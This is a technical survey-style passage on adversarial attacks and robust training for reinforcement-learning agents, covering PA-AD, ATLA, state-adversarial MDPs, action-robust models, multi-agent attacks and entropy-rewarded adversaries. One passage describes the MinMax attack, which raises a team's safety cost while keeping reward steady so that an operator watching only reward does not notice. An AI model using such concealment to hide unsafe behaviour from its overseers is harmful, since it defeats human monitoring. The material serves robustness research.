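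This implies PA-AD's main guarantee, that for a fixed agent and any budget, the best possible director and the generator together form an optimal adversary. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, an agent that reacts only to its current observation, a generator that solves its problem exactly, and a director that has found its best policy. ATLA's adversary is also optimal in principle, so PA-AD's advantage is that its learning problem is usually smaller.

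In practice, Sun and colleagues relax the generator's problem for agents that randomise, because the exact constraint is hard to satisfy. The generator then maximises

$$J(\hat s)=\|\Delta\pi\|+\lambda\cos(\Delta\pi,d)$$

so it can accept a slightly wrong direction in return for a larger change. This version has no optimality guarantee. The weight $\lambda$ mattered little in tests: between 0.2 and 5, an Ant agent's return under attack stayed between −2239 and −2597. Agents that always take their most probable action need no relaxation, but a gradient method may still miss the best observation, and deep reinforcement learning seldom finds the best director. The theorem shows that the split excludes no optimal attack; it doesn't show that training finds one.

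### Results against ATLA's adversary

On Atari games, with equal numbers of training steps, ATLA's adversary did about as much harm as random noise, while PA-AD's tiny changes to the image cut a Pong agent's score from 21 to −21 and a RoadRunner agent's from 46,278 to 0. On Pong, PA-AD changed each pixel by at most 0.0002 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a twentieth of the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can store. A camera or screen could not carry so small a change, so the attack has to alter the numbers inside the computer.

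Part of PA-AD's lead comes from its use of gradients, which ATLA's adversary does not use. Comparing PA-AD with simpler gradient attacks that have no director is a fairer way to measure what the director adds. One such attack, which just lowers the probability of the agent's preferred action, cut the same Pong agent's score to −14. On Seaquest, it cut the score from 10,650 to 2337, almost as far as PA-AD, which cut it to 2304. The director made more difference on Boxing, where the simpler attack cut the score from 96 to 52 and PA-AD cut it to 19.

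The next table covers the robots from ATLA's experiments, with the same budgets. Each cell gives the return under ATLA's adversary, then the return under PA-AD. The ATLA agents are the version with an LSTM and the penalty. The agents in the last column trained in ATLA's alternating loop with PA-AD as the adversary.

| Robot | Ordinary agent | ATLA agent | Agent trained with PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|
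| Hopper | 636 / 160 | 1772 / 1232 | 1529 / 2521 |
| Walker2d | 1086 / 804 | 3663 / 1224 | 3450 / 2248 |
| HalfCheetah | −660 / −356 | 5058 / 2576 | 4872 / 3840 |
| Ant | −872 / −2580 | 3765 / 220 | 3694 / 2986 |

PA-AD was the stronger attack on the ordinary agents for every robot except HalfCheetah. Against the ATLA agents it was stronger on all four robots, by the widest margin on Ant, which has the longest observations. The ATLA agent for Ant had kept a return of 3765 through all the attacks in the 2021 tests, so those tests had badly overstated its worst-case return.

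On every robot, training against PA-AD raised the agent's lowest return across the attacks that Sun and colleagues tried, by about 300 on Hopper and 2,800 on Ant. However, the agents did adapt to the adversary they trained against. Under ATLA's adversary, agents trained with ATLA scored higher than those trained with PA-AD on all four robots, though by at most 243 points. The Hopper agent trained with PA-AD scored lower against ATLA's adversary than against PA-AD.

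PA-AD also beat ATLA's adversary on MountainCar, where the observation has only two numbers, so a smaller action space can't explain all of its advantage. PA-AD cut the return to −199.45, close to the minimum of −200, while ATLA's adversary reached −128 in the same number of steps. Sun and colleagues attribute this to PA-AD's rule of always making the largest allowed change. MountainCar's reward gives little information about which small shifts help, and an adversary that makes only large changes has less to explore. On CartPole, another small problem, both adversaries became equally strong, but PA-AD learned faster.

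PA-AD also needs less tuning. On Walker2d, Sun and colleagues tried 216 combinations of settings for each adversary. Only one of the combinations for ATLA's adversary brought the agent's return below 2000, and most left it between 4000 and 4500, while about a fifth of PA-AD's combinations brought it below 2000. This helps in joint training, where nobody can retune the adversary each time the agent changes. PA-AD took 20 to 24% less time to train on Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant, despite its additional gradient computations. But when an agent has many more actions than numbers in its observation, the split makes the learning problem larger, and Sun and colleagues recommend ATLA's adversary instead.

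### Three kinds of generator

PA-AD normally uses the cheapest generator, a single step of the fast gradient sign method applied to the objective $J$:

$$\hat s=s+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\hat s}J\big)$$

In the two-reading example this step is exact because $2x-y$ is linear. It can fail when the network's response is nonlinear. Suppose the agent moves right with probability $\sigma\big(2x-y+30(x-0.3)^2\big)$ and the adversary can alter only $x$. The gradient at $x=0.3$ is still positive, so the adversary lowers $x$, but a full step to 0.2 raises the probability from 0.599 to 0.622. The best false reading is about 0.267, which lowers the probability to 0.591.

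*Projected gradient descent* avoids this mistake by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient after each one. If a step takes a reading outside the perturbation set, the method moves it back to the edge. With steps of 0.01, it would stop close to 0.267. It can still settle on an observation that is only locally optimal, and thirty steps require thirty gradient computations for each of the agent's actions.

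Sun and colleagues attacked Atari agents that other groups had already trained to be robust, crafting each observation in thirty steps of a tenth of the budget. They also gave thirty steps to the attacks without a director, so these tests show the director's contribution more clearly. When each pixel could change by up to 3/255, a RoadRunner agent scored 9,808 under the strongest of the other attacks and 1,366 under PA-AD. A robust BankHeist agent lost no score to any attack at 1/255. Its makers had verified that in over 98% of cases no allowed observation changed its action, so the generator could rarely produce the change that the director chose.

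A trained network can also serve as the generator. *Enhancing the Robustness of QMIX against State-adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2023) mentions one design, the Adversarial Transformer Network, which learns to produce the perturbation and attaches easily to the agent's policy network. Once trained, such a network needs one forward pass per step and no gradients. Its weakness in joint training is that it has learned the weaknesses of earlier versions of the agent and needs further training to catch up as the agent changes, whereas a gradient step always uses the agent's current weights.

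Guo and colleagues adapted ATLA and PA-AD to teams of units in the game StarCraft II. Their version of ATLA perturbs every unit's observation. In their version of PA-AD, the director picks a target action for every unit, and a gradient step changes each observation to favour that action over the one the unit would have chosen. The director, like the team, chooses among a few actions for each unit, so QMIX, the algorithm that trains the team, can also train the director.

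### Picking joint actions first

*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) also chooses target actions before crafting observations, but without a learned director. Its MinMax attack targets trained teams that must keep a safety cost low while earning reward. The adversary falsifies some team members' observations and tries to raise the safety cost without lowering the reward, so that an operator who watches only the reward won't notice the attack.

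The attack has two stages at every step. Stage I searches for the joint action $a_M$ of the compromised agents that a critic $Q$ rates as worst, on the assumption that their teammates will partly compensate:

$$a_M^{*}=\arg\max_{a_M}\ \min_{\|v_j\|\le\alpha\sigma_j}\ Q\big(s,\,a_M,\,\{a_j+v_j\}\big)$$

Here $a_j$ is the normal action of an uncompromised teammate $j$, $v_j$ is its correction, and $\alpha\sigma_j$ limits the correction to a multiple of the usual spread of its actions. The attack alternates gradient steps on the corrections with gradient steps on the compromised agents' actions. It must optimise these actions jointly because two changes that are harmless separately may together cause a collision. Stage II then uses projected gradient steps to find the allowed observations that bring each compromised agent's output as close as possible to its target. One version of the attack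 uses a critic that estimates the safety cost, and another uses the reward critic.

Stage I gets no feedback on whether Stage II succeeded, so it can keep choosing target actions that no allowed observation produces. PA-AD's director would learn to avoid such actions. The critic's estimates also assume that the team returns to normal behaviour after this step, while a learned director accounts for the attack continuing. However, the MinMax attack needs no training of its own once the critic exists.

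Zhu and colleagues compared the MinMax attack with four other observation attacks on a task in which six agents control a simulated hand. With three agents compromised, MinMax raised the safety cost of a team trained with the MAPPO-Lag algorithm from 0 to 21.4, while the reward stayed slightly above normal. An attack that maximises the predicted cost without modelling the teammates raised the cost to 18.6. Both figures have standard deviations above 9, so MinMax's lead is uncertain. For a team trained with another algorithm, MACPO, MinMax raised the cost from 66.1 to 129.8, and random noise raised it to 128.8. Noise also lowered that team's reward, so MinMax's main advantage there was concealment.

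The attack was often strongest at a medium perturbation budget of about 0.06. A perfect search would never do worse with a larger budget, since it could reuse the smaller perturbation, so the search probably missed the best perturbations at larger budgets. The attack takes about 0.6 seconds per step, which is practical for testing a finished team but slow for joint training, where five million steps would take 35 days without parallel simulation.

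### False observations and altered actions together

An adversary that can interfere with actions as well as falsify observations can change the agent's behavior in ways that the generator's false observations alone cannot. In the two-reading example, the agent still moves right 52.5% of the time under the worst false reading. If a second attacker turns 10% of those moves into moves left, the agent moves right only 47% of the time. Action-robust MDPs model interference with actions alone.

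Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study the combination in teams. They call their model a *joint-adversarial Dec-POMDP*. A Dec-POMDP is a decision process in which several agents share a reward but each sees only part of the state. With the two attackers, each step runs in this order:

1. The environment produces the agents' true observations $o$.
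2. The observation attacker replaces them with $\tilde o$.
3. The agents read $\tilde o$ and choose a joint action $\hat a$.
4. The action attacker sees the true state and $\hat a$, and outputs the action $\tilde a$ that the agents actually carry out.
5. The environment moves to the next state and gives a reward, both based on $\tilde a$.

Their equivalence theorem states that, for fixed attackers, an ordinary Dec-POMDP exists in which every joint policy has the same value as it has under attack. The false observations become that problem's normal observations, and the action attacker becomes part of its dynamics. Averaged over the executed action, the transition probability is

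$$\tilde P(s'\mid s,\hat a)=\sum_{\tilde a}\pi_{\text{adv}}(\tilde a\mid s,\hat a)\,P(s'\mid s,\tilde a)$$

In practice, any standard algorithm for training teams can therefore train them under attack without modification. The theorem extends the single-agent result that a fixed adversary leaves the agent with a partially observable problem. Neither result covers attackers that are still changing.

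Lee and colleagues' method, IBAL, uses attackers that try to break up cooperation. Neither attacker earns a reward when the team's return falls, so this is not a zero-sum game like RARL's. Instead, they minimise *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces the entropy of another. If two soldiers each attack or retreat with equal probability and always do the same, their actions share 1 bit of mutual information. If they decide independently, the figure is zero. IBAL splits the team at random into a small group $G_1$ and a larger group $G_2$ at the start of each episode, and measures the influence between them in two parts:

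$$I\big(o^{G_1}_{t+1};a^{G_2}_t\mid a^{G_1}_t,\tau_t\big)+I\big(a^{G_1}_t;a^{G_2}_t\mid\tau_t\big)$$

where $\tau_t$ is the history so far. The first term measures how much the other group's actions affect what $G_1$ sees next, and the second measures how closely the two groups coordinate their actions.

The observation attacker reduces the first term by *masking*, or setting chosen entries of an observation to zero. It scores each entry by its mutual information with the other group's actions and masks the $L$ entries with the highest scores. In one StarCraft example with eight marines, $G_1$ was a single marine and $L$ was 35, five entries for each teammate. The highest-scoring entries were the ones that encode the teammates, so after masking the marine could not see them. During training, the attacker hides each group from the other. The attacker's limit is $L$, and there is no $\epsilon$.

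The action attacker reduces the second term. With probability $P_{\text{act}}$, it replaces $G_1$'s joint action with the one that has the least mutual information with $G_2$'s. This is often a retreat, in which marines leave the front line and a medical unit flies away from the wounded. IBAL raises the upper limit on $P_{\text{act}}$ whenever the team's success rate passes a threshold. Lee and colleagues argue that attacks based on estimated values are less consistent, because QMIX's estimates are unreliable for actions the team seldom takes. Such attacks often just made units move back and forth.

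Lee and colleagues tested IBAL on six StarCraft maps against eight other training methods, including ATLA, with five random seeds each. They report that IBAL consistently had higher win rates than the other robust methods, both under attack and when they removed a teammate or lowered the units' starting health. Teams trained against gradient-based false observations, or against an earlier action attack called Wolfpack, withstood those attacks but did much worse under IBAL's. In the main comparison, Lee and colleagues did not test IBAL's teams against a learned observation adversary such as ATLA's or PA-AD.

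Leaving out either attacker during training substantially lowered the win rate on the map with eight marines when one teammate was removed at test time. Masking entries at random helped less than masking those with the most mutual information. Lee and colleagues also kept the choice of entries the same and changed only what the attacker did to them. The table gives win rates with one teammate removed on the eight-marine map and on MMM, the map with the medical unit.

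| Attack on the selected entries during training | Eight marines | MMM |
|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 88.4% | 88.7% |
| Random noise | 78.1% | 71.9% |
| Gradient step | 38.5% | 77.6% |

Training against the gradient step gave the worst results on one map and the second best on the other. The test favours masking because StarCraft observations also show a dead or distant teammate as zeros, so a team trained with masking has already practised for a missing member. On a map with five units per side, training worked best when the small group never had more than one member. Larger groups could make the attack too severe for the team to learn from.

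## What deterministic and stochastic adversaries teach

ATLA's adversary and PA-AD's director are both trained to find the most damaging attack on the current agent. Against a fixed agent, some deterministic adversary is always at least as damaging as any stochastic one. Stochastic adversaries may still be useful in joint training, because the agent changes and what it learns depends on how it can respond to the attacks it meets.

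### Why a fixed agent has a deterministic worst case

The result follows from the merged MDP of the joint training loop, which Zhang and colleagues construct in Lemma 1 of their 2020 paper. An MDP has a deterministic optimal policy, at least when it has finitely many states and actions.

Suppose that in some state the adversary can show a car one of three false positions, which lead to expected returns of 30, 50 and 90. An adversary that picks between the first two with equal probability gives the car an expected return of 40, while one that always shows the first gives it 30. No distribution over the three positions can bring the expected return below 30, because an average is never lower than the smallest number in it. The same argument applies in every state, so any stochastic adversary can be made deterministic, with at least as much damage to the agent, by replacing its random choice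 in each state with the observation that gives the agent the lowest expected return.

Stochastic adversaries are not necessarily weaker than deterministic ones. If two false positions both leave the car with 30, any mixture of them also leaves it with 30. Against an agent with memory, the worst adversary may show different observations in the same state at different times, but it does not need to randomise if it knows what the agent has seen.

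Zhang and colleagues assume that the adversary is deterministic, has no memory and does not change, because many attacks compute the false observation from the current state and a network with frozen weights. This assumption fits an attack on a finished agent well, but the adversary in joint training changes over time, a case they leave to future work.

### The swap game

A small game shows the difference. The state is left or right with equal probability, and a sensor reports it to the agent. The agent picks a side and earns 1 if its choice matches the state and 0 otherwise. The adversary can reverse the report, but it must decide whether to do so before it knows the state.

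Let $q$ be the probability that the adversary swaps the report, and $t$ the probability that the agent follows the report instead of picking the opposite side. The agent is right when it follows an honest report or inverts a swapped one, so its expected return is

$$u(t,q)=t(1-q)+(1-t)q$$

The deterministic result holds while the agent stays fixed. If the agent follows 80% of reports, an adversary that always swaps them leaves it with 0.2, and one that swaps them half the time leaves it with 0.5. In the table, the adversary is fixed instead, and the agent learns its best response.

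| The adversary swaps | The agent learns to | Return in training | Later return on honest reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| never | follow | 1 | 1 |
| 25% of the time | follow | 0.75 | 1 |
| 50% of the time | do anything | 0.5 | between 0 and 1 |
| 75% of the time | invert | 0.75 | 0 |
| always | invert | 1 | 0 |

An adversary that always swaps does the most damage to an agent that trusts its sensor, but only until the agent adapts. A report that is always wrong is as informative as one that is always right, so the agent learns to invert it and earns 1 every time. The agent then misreads every correct report. An adversary that swaps half the time makes the report uninformative, so every agent earns 0.5 on average against it.

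The equilibrium follows from writing the return in two ways. As $u=q+t(1-2q)$, it shows that the agent should follow reports when $q$ is below one half and invert them when $q$ is above it. Its best response therefore earns the larger of $q$ and $1-q$, which is lowest at $q=\tfrac12$. As $u=t+q(1-2t)$, it shows that the adversary can hold the agent to the smaller of $t$ and $1-t$, which is highest at $t=\tfrac12$. At the equilibrium both probabilities are one half and the return is 0.5, whoever commits first. (Two players that learn in turns may circle this point without settling on it.)

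For a fixed agent, the return is linear in $q$, so it is lowest at one end of the range, where the adversary never swaps or always swaps. If the agent adapts, the return is the larger of $q$ and $1-q$, which is lowest at $q = 1/2$, so the adversary has to randomise to minimise it.

The half-and-half adversary also gives the agent no reason to change its policy, because at $q=\tfrac12$ the return does not depend on $t$. An agent that began by following every report can go on doing so, and it will earn nothing if the adversary later swaps every time. Randomising stops the agent from learning to invert, but it does not by itself lead the agent to $t=\tfrac12$, a policy that also halves the clean return. Training against an adversary that swaps 25% of the time leaves the clean return at 1 but provides no protection against one that always swaps.

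In this game only the adversary has to randomise. The agent can reach $t=\tfrac12$ by always picking left. It then follows the reports that read left and goes against those that read right, and it is correct half the time whatever the adversary does.

### When the adversary sees the true state

In an SA-MDP, the adversary sees the true state before it chooses a perturbation, so in the swap game it could show "left" in both states. This deterministic attack limits every agent to 0.5, as the coin toss does. An adversary that sees the state therefore needs randomness only if the perturbation set prevents it from hiding the same information with a fixed rule.

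Suppose a car is at one of the three exits of a roundabout, each with equal probability, and earns a reward of 1 for naming the correct exit. The adversary can show the true exit or the next one clockwise. It cannot show the same reading at all three exits, so a deterministic adversary can make at most two look alike, for example by showing exit 2 when the car is at exit 1 or exit 2. The car can name exit 3 with certainty but has to guess between the other two, so it is right two thirds of the time. If the adversary instead shows the true exit or the next one with equal probability, each reading is equally likely to come from either of two exits, and the car is right half the time.

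The car also needs to randomise if it commits first. If it always answers a given reading with the same exit, the adversary can make it wrong at two of the three exits. If it tosses a coin to choose between the exit shown and the one before it, the car is right half the time whatever the adversary shows.

| Who commits first | Car's return if that player is deterministic | Car's return if that player randomises |
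|---|---|---|
| Car | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Adversary | 2/3 | 1/2 |

Randomness does not always help an adversary in this way. Suppose the car must name its position to the nearest metre on a long straight road, and the reading may be off by up to ten metres. A deterministic adversary can divide the road into stretches of 21 positions and always show the middle of the current stretch. No stochastic adversary can hide more than this, because the midpoints of neighbouring stretches are too far apart to produce the same reading. The case for a stochastic adversary depends partly on how the perturbation sets of different states overlap, not only on the agent's ability to adapt.

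### When the agent should randomise

Zhang and colleagues used the three-state ring from the background section to study randomness in the agent's policy. The agent earns a reward of 1 for moving on in the first state and for staying in the other two. The adversary can show the agent any state in place of the true one. A memoryless deterministic agent has eight policies, one for each way of assigning "stay" or "move" to the three observations. The table gives the worst-case return from each starting state, with a discount factor of 0.99.

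| Policy | From the first state | From the second | From the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six deterministic policies that react to the observation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always move | 33.67 | 33.00 | 33.33 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Fair coin toss | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Stay 90% of the time | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |

Six of the deterministic policies stay on some observations and move on others. These policies earn nothing, because the adversary can always show an observation that triggers the wrong action. An agent that always moves goes round the ring and earns a reward on every third step, which gives $1/(1-0.99^3)\approx33.67$ from the first state. An agent that always stays earns a reward at every step if it starts in the second or third state, but if it starts in the first state it never leaves.

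The fair coin toss earns 50 in all three states. Always moving earns less in all three, and always staying earns less in the first. This proves Theorem 3 of Zhang and colleagues, which states that some SA-MDPs have a stochastic policy that no deterministic policy can match in every state. An ordinary MDP has no such stochastic policy.

A stochastic policy that stays 90% of the time, whatever the agent observes, earns more than the coin toss from every starting state. Zhang and colleagues do not discuss this policy, but its returns follow from the same rules. Like the coin toss, it spends about a third of its time in each state in the long run, but in the two states where staying is rewarded, it collects the reward on 90% of its steps instead of 50%. It still leaves the first state after ten steps on average.

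By Theorem 4, an SA-MDP may have no policy that is best in every state. Such a policy would have to earn 100 from the second and third states, because always staying does. It would therefore have to stay whichever state it saw, including the first, since the adversary could otherwise make the agent move by showing it the first state when it was in the second or third. But always staying earns 0 from the first state, where the coin toss earns 50.

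One way round this is to weight the states by how likely the agent is to start in them. *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) does this for teams in which an adversary falsifies each member's observation. It first extends the negative result to these teams, which may have no policy that is optimal in every state and no *robust Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies for the agents and their adversaries in which no player can do better by changing only its own policy, whatever the starting state. It then proves that, with finitely many states and actions, there is always a policy that maximises the worst-case return averaged over the starting states. Joint training already optimises an average of this kind, because its episodes begin in states drawn from a fixed distribution.

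On the ring, the starting distribution determines whether the agent should randomise. The adversary can show the same state at every step, so a policy that reacts to its observations cannot have a better worst case than one that ignores them. The search for the best policy therefore only needs to vary the probability of staying. If the agent always starts in the first state, staying with probability of about 0.9 is best and gives a return of 60.7, compared with 33.67 for the best deterministic policy. If it starts in each state equally often, always staying is best, with an average return of 66.7, and randomising lowers the return.

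Both theorems concern policies without memory. An agent that knows it starts in the first state and can count its steps would earn 100 by moving once and then staying forever, without randomising or using any observations. Zhang and colleagues suggest studying policies with memory in further work. For an agent with an LSTM, as in ATLA's stronger versions, the ring example is a much weaker reason to randomise.

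### Restricting the adversary

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, object that examples such as the ring are exceptional. They restrict the adversary to observations that leave the best action unchanged. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then acting optimally with no adversary present, and let $a^*(s)$ be the action for which this return is highest. The adversary may show $\hat s$ in place of $s$ only if $\hat s$ is in the new perturbation set

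$$B^*(s)=\big\{\hat s\in B(s):\ a^*(\hat s)=a^*(s)\big\}$$

They call the result an *intrinsic state-adversarial MDP* and prove that it always has a deterministic, memoryless policy that is best in every state under the strongest adversary. This is the same policy that is optimal with no adversary. The proof follows almost immediately from the definition, since no allowed observation can make a perfect agent choose a different action. If the restriction is realistic, robustness need not reduce the return an agent earns without an adversary.

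The restriction makes the adversary harmless in both of the small games above. On the ring, the adversary can only exchange the second and third states, which have the same best action, so the optimal policy keeps its return of 100. In the swap game, the adversary can do nothing because the two states have different best actions.

How much the objection matters therefore depends on how often a permitted observation has a different best action from the true state. Li and colleagues argue that this is rare. They prove that the states where it can happen all lie within $\epsilon$ of a point where two actions tie for best or where $Q^*$ jumps, and they estimate the volume of this region as roughly $\epsilon^d$, where $d$ is the number of readings in the state. This estimate is right if the ties occur only at isolated points. But if $Q^*$ is continuous and different regions have different best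 actions, the ties form the boundaries between those regions. A band around a boundary has a volume proportional to $\epsilon$, which is far larger than $\epsilon^d$ when $d$ is large.

The band can even contain most states. Suppose an agent reads 100 independent numbers, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and should turn right if their average is above 0.5. The average is usually within 0.03 of 0.5, and an adversary that can shift each reading by 0.05 can move the average by almost 0.05, which is enough to change the apparent best action in about nine states out of ten. This is an extreme case because robot readings are not independent, but it shows that a small $\epsilon$ does not guarantee that ambiguous states are rare.

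The restriction is more convincing for Atari games, where a change of 1/255 in each pixel seldom hides anything that matters to a good player. Li and colleagues report that, on four games, their agents scored almost the same with and without a ten-step gradient attack. The restriction is less convincing for a car whose GPS may be two metres off, because the correct way to steer beside a wall differs from the correct way to steer two metres from it.

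If the ordinary optimal policy is already robust, the fragility of trained agents needs another explanation. Li and colleagues attribute it to the way training measures error. An agent that learns action values usually reduces its average error, which can leave large errors in small regions of the state space. In one example, they prove that nearly every state can be within $\epsilon$ of such a region even though the agent plays almost perfectly without an adversary. Their own method instead reduces an approximation of the largest error. On this account, an adversary's role in training is to find the network's mistakes, and it would matter how many different ones it finds, even though the final policy need not be random.

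### Replacing an action or blending it

Adversaries that interfere with actions provide a cleaner comparison, because a small change in the rules determines whether randomness matters. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) defines two models in which both the agent and the adversary see the true state.

In the *probabilistic action-robust MDP*, or PR-MDP, the adversary's action replaces the agent's with probability $\alpha$. The executed policy is the mixture

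$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(a\mid s)=(1-\alpha)\,\pi(a\mid s)+\alpha\,\bar\pi(a\mid s)$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the adversary's policy. In the *noisy action-robust MDP*, or NR-MDP, the environment always executes a blend of the two actions, $(1-\alpha)a+\alpha b$, where $a$ is the agent's action and $b$ the adversary's. Tessler and colleagues compare replacement to a sudden push on a robot, and blending to a constant force such as extra weight.

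A PR-MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy for each player, and it does not matter which player commits first. The two choices never combine within a step, so the value of a state splits into two separate problems:

$$v(s)=(1-\alpha)\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\Big]+\alpha\min_b\Big[r(s,b)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,b)\,v(s')\Big]$$

Suppose that three actions are worth 10, 6 and 2, counting later rewards under continued attack, and that $\alpha=0.1$. The agent chooses the action worth 10 and the adversary chooses the one worth 2, so the expected value is $0.9\times10+0.1\times2=9.2$. Neither would change its choice if it knew the other's. The agent still faces random interference, because the environment randomly selects whose action to execute at each step, but the adversary gains nothing by randomizing its choice.

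*Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) uses the same model with $\alpha$ as an upper limit and relates the model to total variation distance. Replacing a fraction $\alpha$ of the actions moves the policy by at most $\alpha$ in that distance, so a PR-MDP perturbs the policy directly. An agent can defend against false observations by ignoring them, as on the ring, but this defence is unavailable when the adversary replaces its action.

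Blending is different because the effect of one player's action depends on the other's. To prove that the agent may have to randomise, Tessler and colleagues use a problem with a single state, where actions lie between −1 and 1 and the reward is the square of the executed action. With $\alpha=0.25$, an agent that always plays 1 meets an adversary that plays −1. The executed action is $0.75-0.25=0.5$, for a reward of 0.25. If the agent plays 1 or −1 by a coin toss, the adversary does not know which way to push. The expected reward is

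$$(1-\alpha)^2+\alpha^2b^2$$

and the adversary can do no better than $b=0$, which leaves the agent with 0.5625. Here the agent has to randomise and the adversary does not.

Reversing the sign of the reward reverses the roles and gives a simple example of what each kind of adversary teaches. Suppose a car should keep its wheel straight, and its reward at each step is minus the square of the wheel's angle, with positive angles to the right. The angle is $0.75a+0.25b$, where $a$ is the car's action and $b$ is the adversary's, so the adversary can push the wheel a little to either side. Without an adversary, the angle is $a$.

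| Adversary in training | What the car learns | Loss in training | Loss with no adversary | Loss under the worst adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always pushes right | $a=-1/3$ | 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Pushes left or right by coin toss | $a=0$ | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |

Under a constant push, the car learns to steer against it. The car then has no loss in training, but it veers left when the push stops and does even worse when the push reverses. Against the random push, the expected loss is $0.5625a^2+0.0625$, which is lowest at $a=0$, so the car learns to keep straight. That policy is also the best one with no adversary and under the worst adversary. In the swap game, every policy gave the agent the same expected reward against the equilibrium adversary, whereas here the robust policy does best. What a stochastic adversary teaches therefore depends on the shape of the agent's reward as well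 as on the adversary.

The agent's own randomness helps only if the adversary moves before seeing the result. In the squared-reward problem, an adversary that saw whether the coin had come up 1 or −1 would push the opposite way each time, and the reward would fall back to 0.25. IBAL's action attacker sees the action that each agent has chosen, so this kind of randomness gives its teams no protection within the step. By contrast, Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, let the adversary add a bounded disturbance $\delta$ that it fixes before the agent draws its action. Their method trains a critic on the worst-case target

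$$R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\,Q_{\text{adv}}(s',a'+\delta)\Big]$$

The critic averages over the agent's sampled actions before taking the minimum over disturbances, so the same disturbance applies to all of them and the agent can benefit from randomising. Nie and colleagues combine this critic with TD3, which learns a deterministic policy, and with PPO, which learns a stochastic one, so only the PPO version can benefit in this way.

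### Replacement and blending in practice

Tessler and colleagues tested both models on simulated robots with a variant of DDPG in which the agent and the adversary are both deterministic networks. They acknowledge that this restriction is harmless in theory for replacement but not for blending. On Hopper, they trained five agents for each combination of settings and tested them on body masses absent from training. With replacement, performance peaked when $\alpha$ was between 0.1 and 0.15 and fell on either side. With blending, small changes in the settings caused large changes in performance, with no clear pattern.

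One might expect this if blending has no equilibrium in deterministic policies, but the experiment does not establish that cause. Tessler and colleagues did not train a stochastic agent or adversary for comparison, and blending did better than replacement on some other robots. On most robots, both models produced agents that beat ordinary DDPG, even with no disturbance. On a pole-balancing task, replacement did worse than ordinary training, possibly because an adversary with $\alpha=0.1$ was too strong for the agent to learn the task.

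Replacement also helped the agent explore. DDPG's policy is deterministic, so it normally needs added noise to try new actions. Agents trained with replacement outperformed the ordinary baseline on Hopper even without that noise, because the adversary's occasional actions took them into states they would not have reached themselves. When Tessler and colleagues used the adversary only in the learning updates, and not while collecting training data, the improvement from replacement disappeared, but blending kept most of its improvement.

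They also tested the prediction that the order of commitment does not matter for replacement. The agent usually makes ten updates for every one by the adversary. When they reversed this ratio, the agents did worse. They suggest either that the agent had too few updates in the same training time, or that training the adversary more fully made the process settle sooner on a solution that was poor for the agent.

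## Adversaries rewarded for entropy

An agent trained against a deterministic adversary can learn to counter only one perturbation. Randomising the perturbations prevents this, but an adversary rewarded only for damage earns nothing extra by randomising once it has found its best attack. An entropy bonus rewards it for continuing to randomise. ATLA gave this bonus a weight of at most 0.003, but later methods made it a central part of the adversary's objective.

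### The objective and its solution

The adversary earns the agent's reward with the sign reversed, plus the temperature $\tau$ times the entropy of its own choice:

$$\max_{\nu}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(-r_t+\tau\,H(\nu(\cdot\mid s_t))\big)\Big]$$

In a single state, let the damage $D(\hat s)$ be the return that the agent loses when the adversary shows it $\hat s$. The adversary needs the probabilities $\nu(\hat s)$ that maximise

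$$\sum_{\hat s}\nu(\hat s)D(\hat s)-\tau\sum_{\hat s}\nu(\hat s)\log\nu(\hat s)$$

and add up to 1. Attaching a multiplier $\lambda$ to that condition and setting the derivative for each $\nu(\hat s)$ to zero gives $D(\hat s)-\tau(\log\nu(\hat s)+1)-\lambda=0$. Since $\lambda$ is the same for every perturbation, it only scales the probabilities, and the solution is

$$\nu(\hat s)=\frac{e^{D(\hat s)/\tau}}{\sum_{\hat s'}e^{D(\hat s')/\tau}}$$

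The table applies this formula to three perturbations that do 10, 9 and 2 units of damage.

| Temperature | Probability of the 10 | Probability of the 9 | Probability of the 2 | Expected damage | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.0002 | 9.73 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.10 | 8.80 | 1.36 |
| Unlimited | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 7 | 1.58 |

The temperature has the same units as the return. If a programmer multiplies every reward by 10, the temperature must also rise tenfold to leave the adversary's behaviour unchanged. Temperatures of 4 in one study and 0.003 in another are therefore not directly comparable.

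Over many steps, $D$ also includes future damage and entropy bonuses. If the adversary chooses its attacks with the optimal probabilities, a state is worth $\tau\log\sum e^{D/\tau}$ to it, so it can prefer a state where it does less damage. At a temperature of 1, a state with a single attack that does 10 units of damage is worth 10, while a state with three attacks that each do 9.5 is worth $9.5+\log 3\approx10.6$. The adversary will therefore try to bring the agent to the second state.

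### What the agent gains for the loss of strength

At a temperature of 1, the adversary gives up 0.27 units of damage, or under 3%. The agent then meets the attack that does 9 units about 2,700 times in 10,000 visits to the state, whereas a deterministic adversary would never show it. A new adversary could still do 9 units of damage to an agent that learned to withstand only the strongest attack, but only 2 to one that learned to withstand both. The variety adds nothing if the defence against one attack also works against the other.

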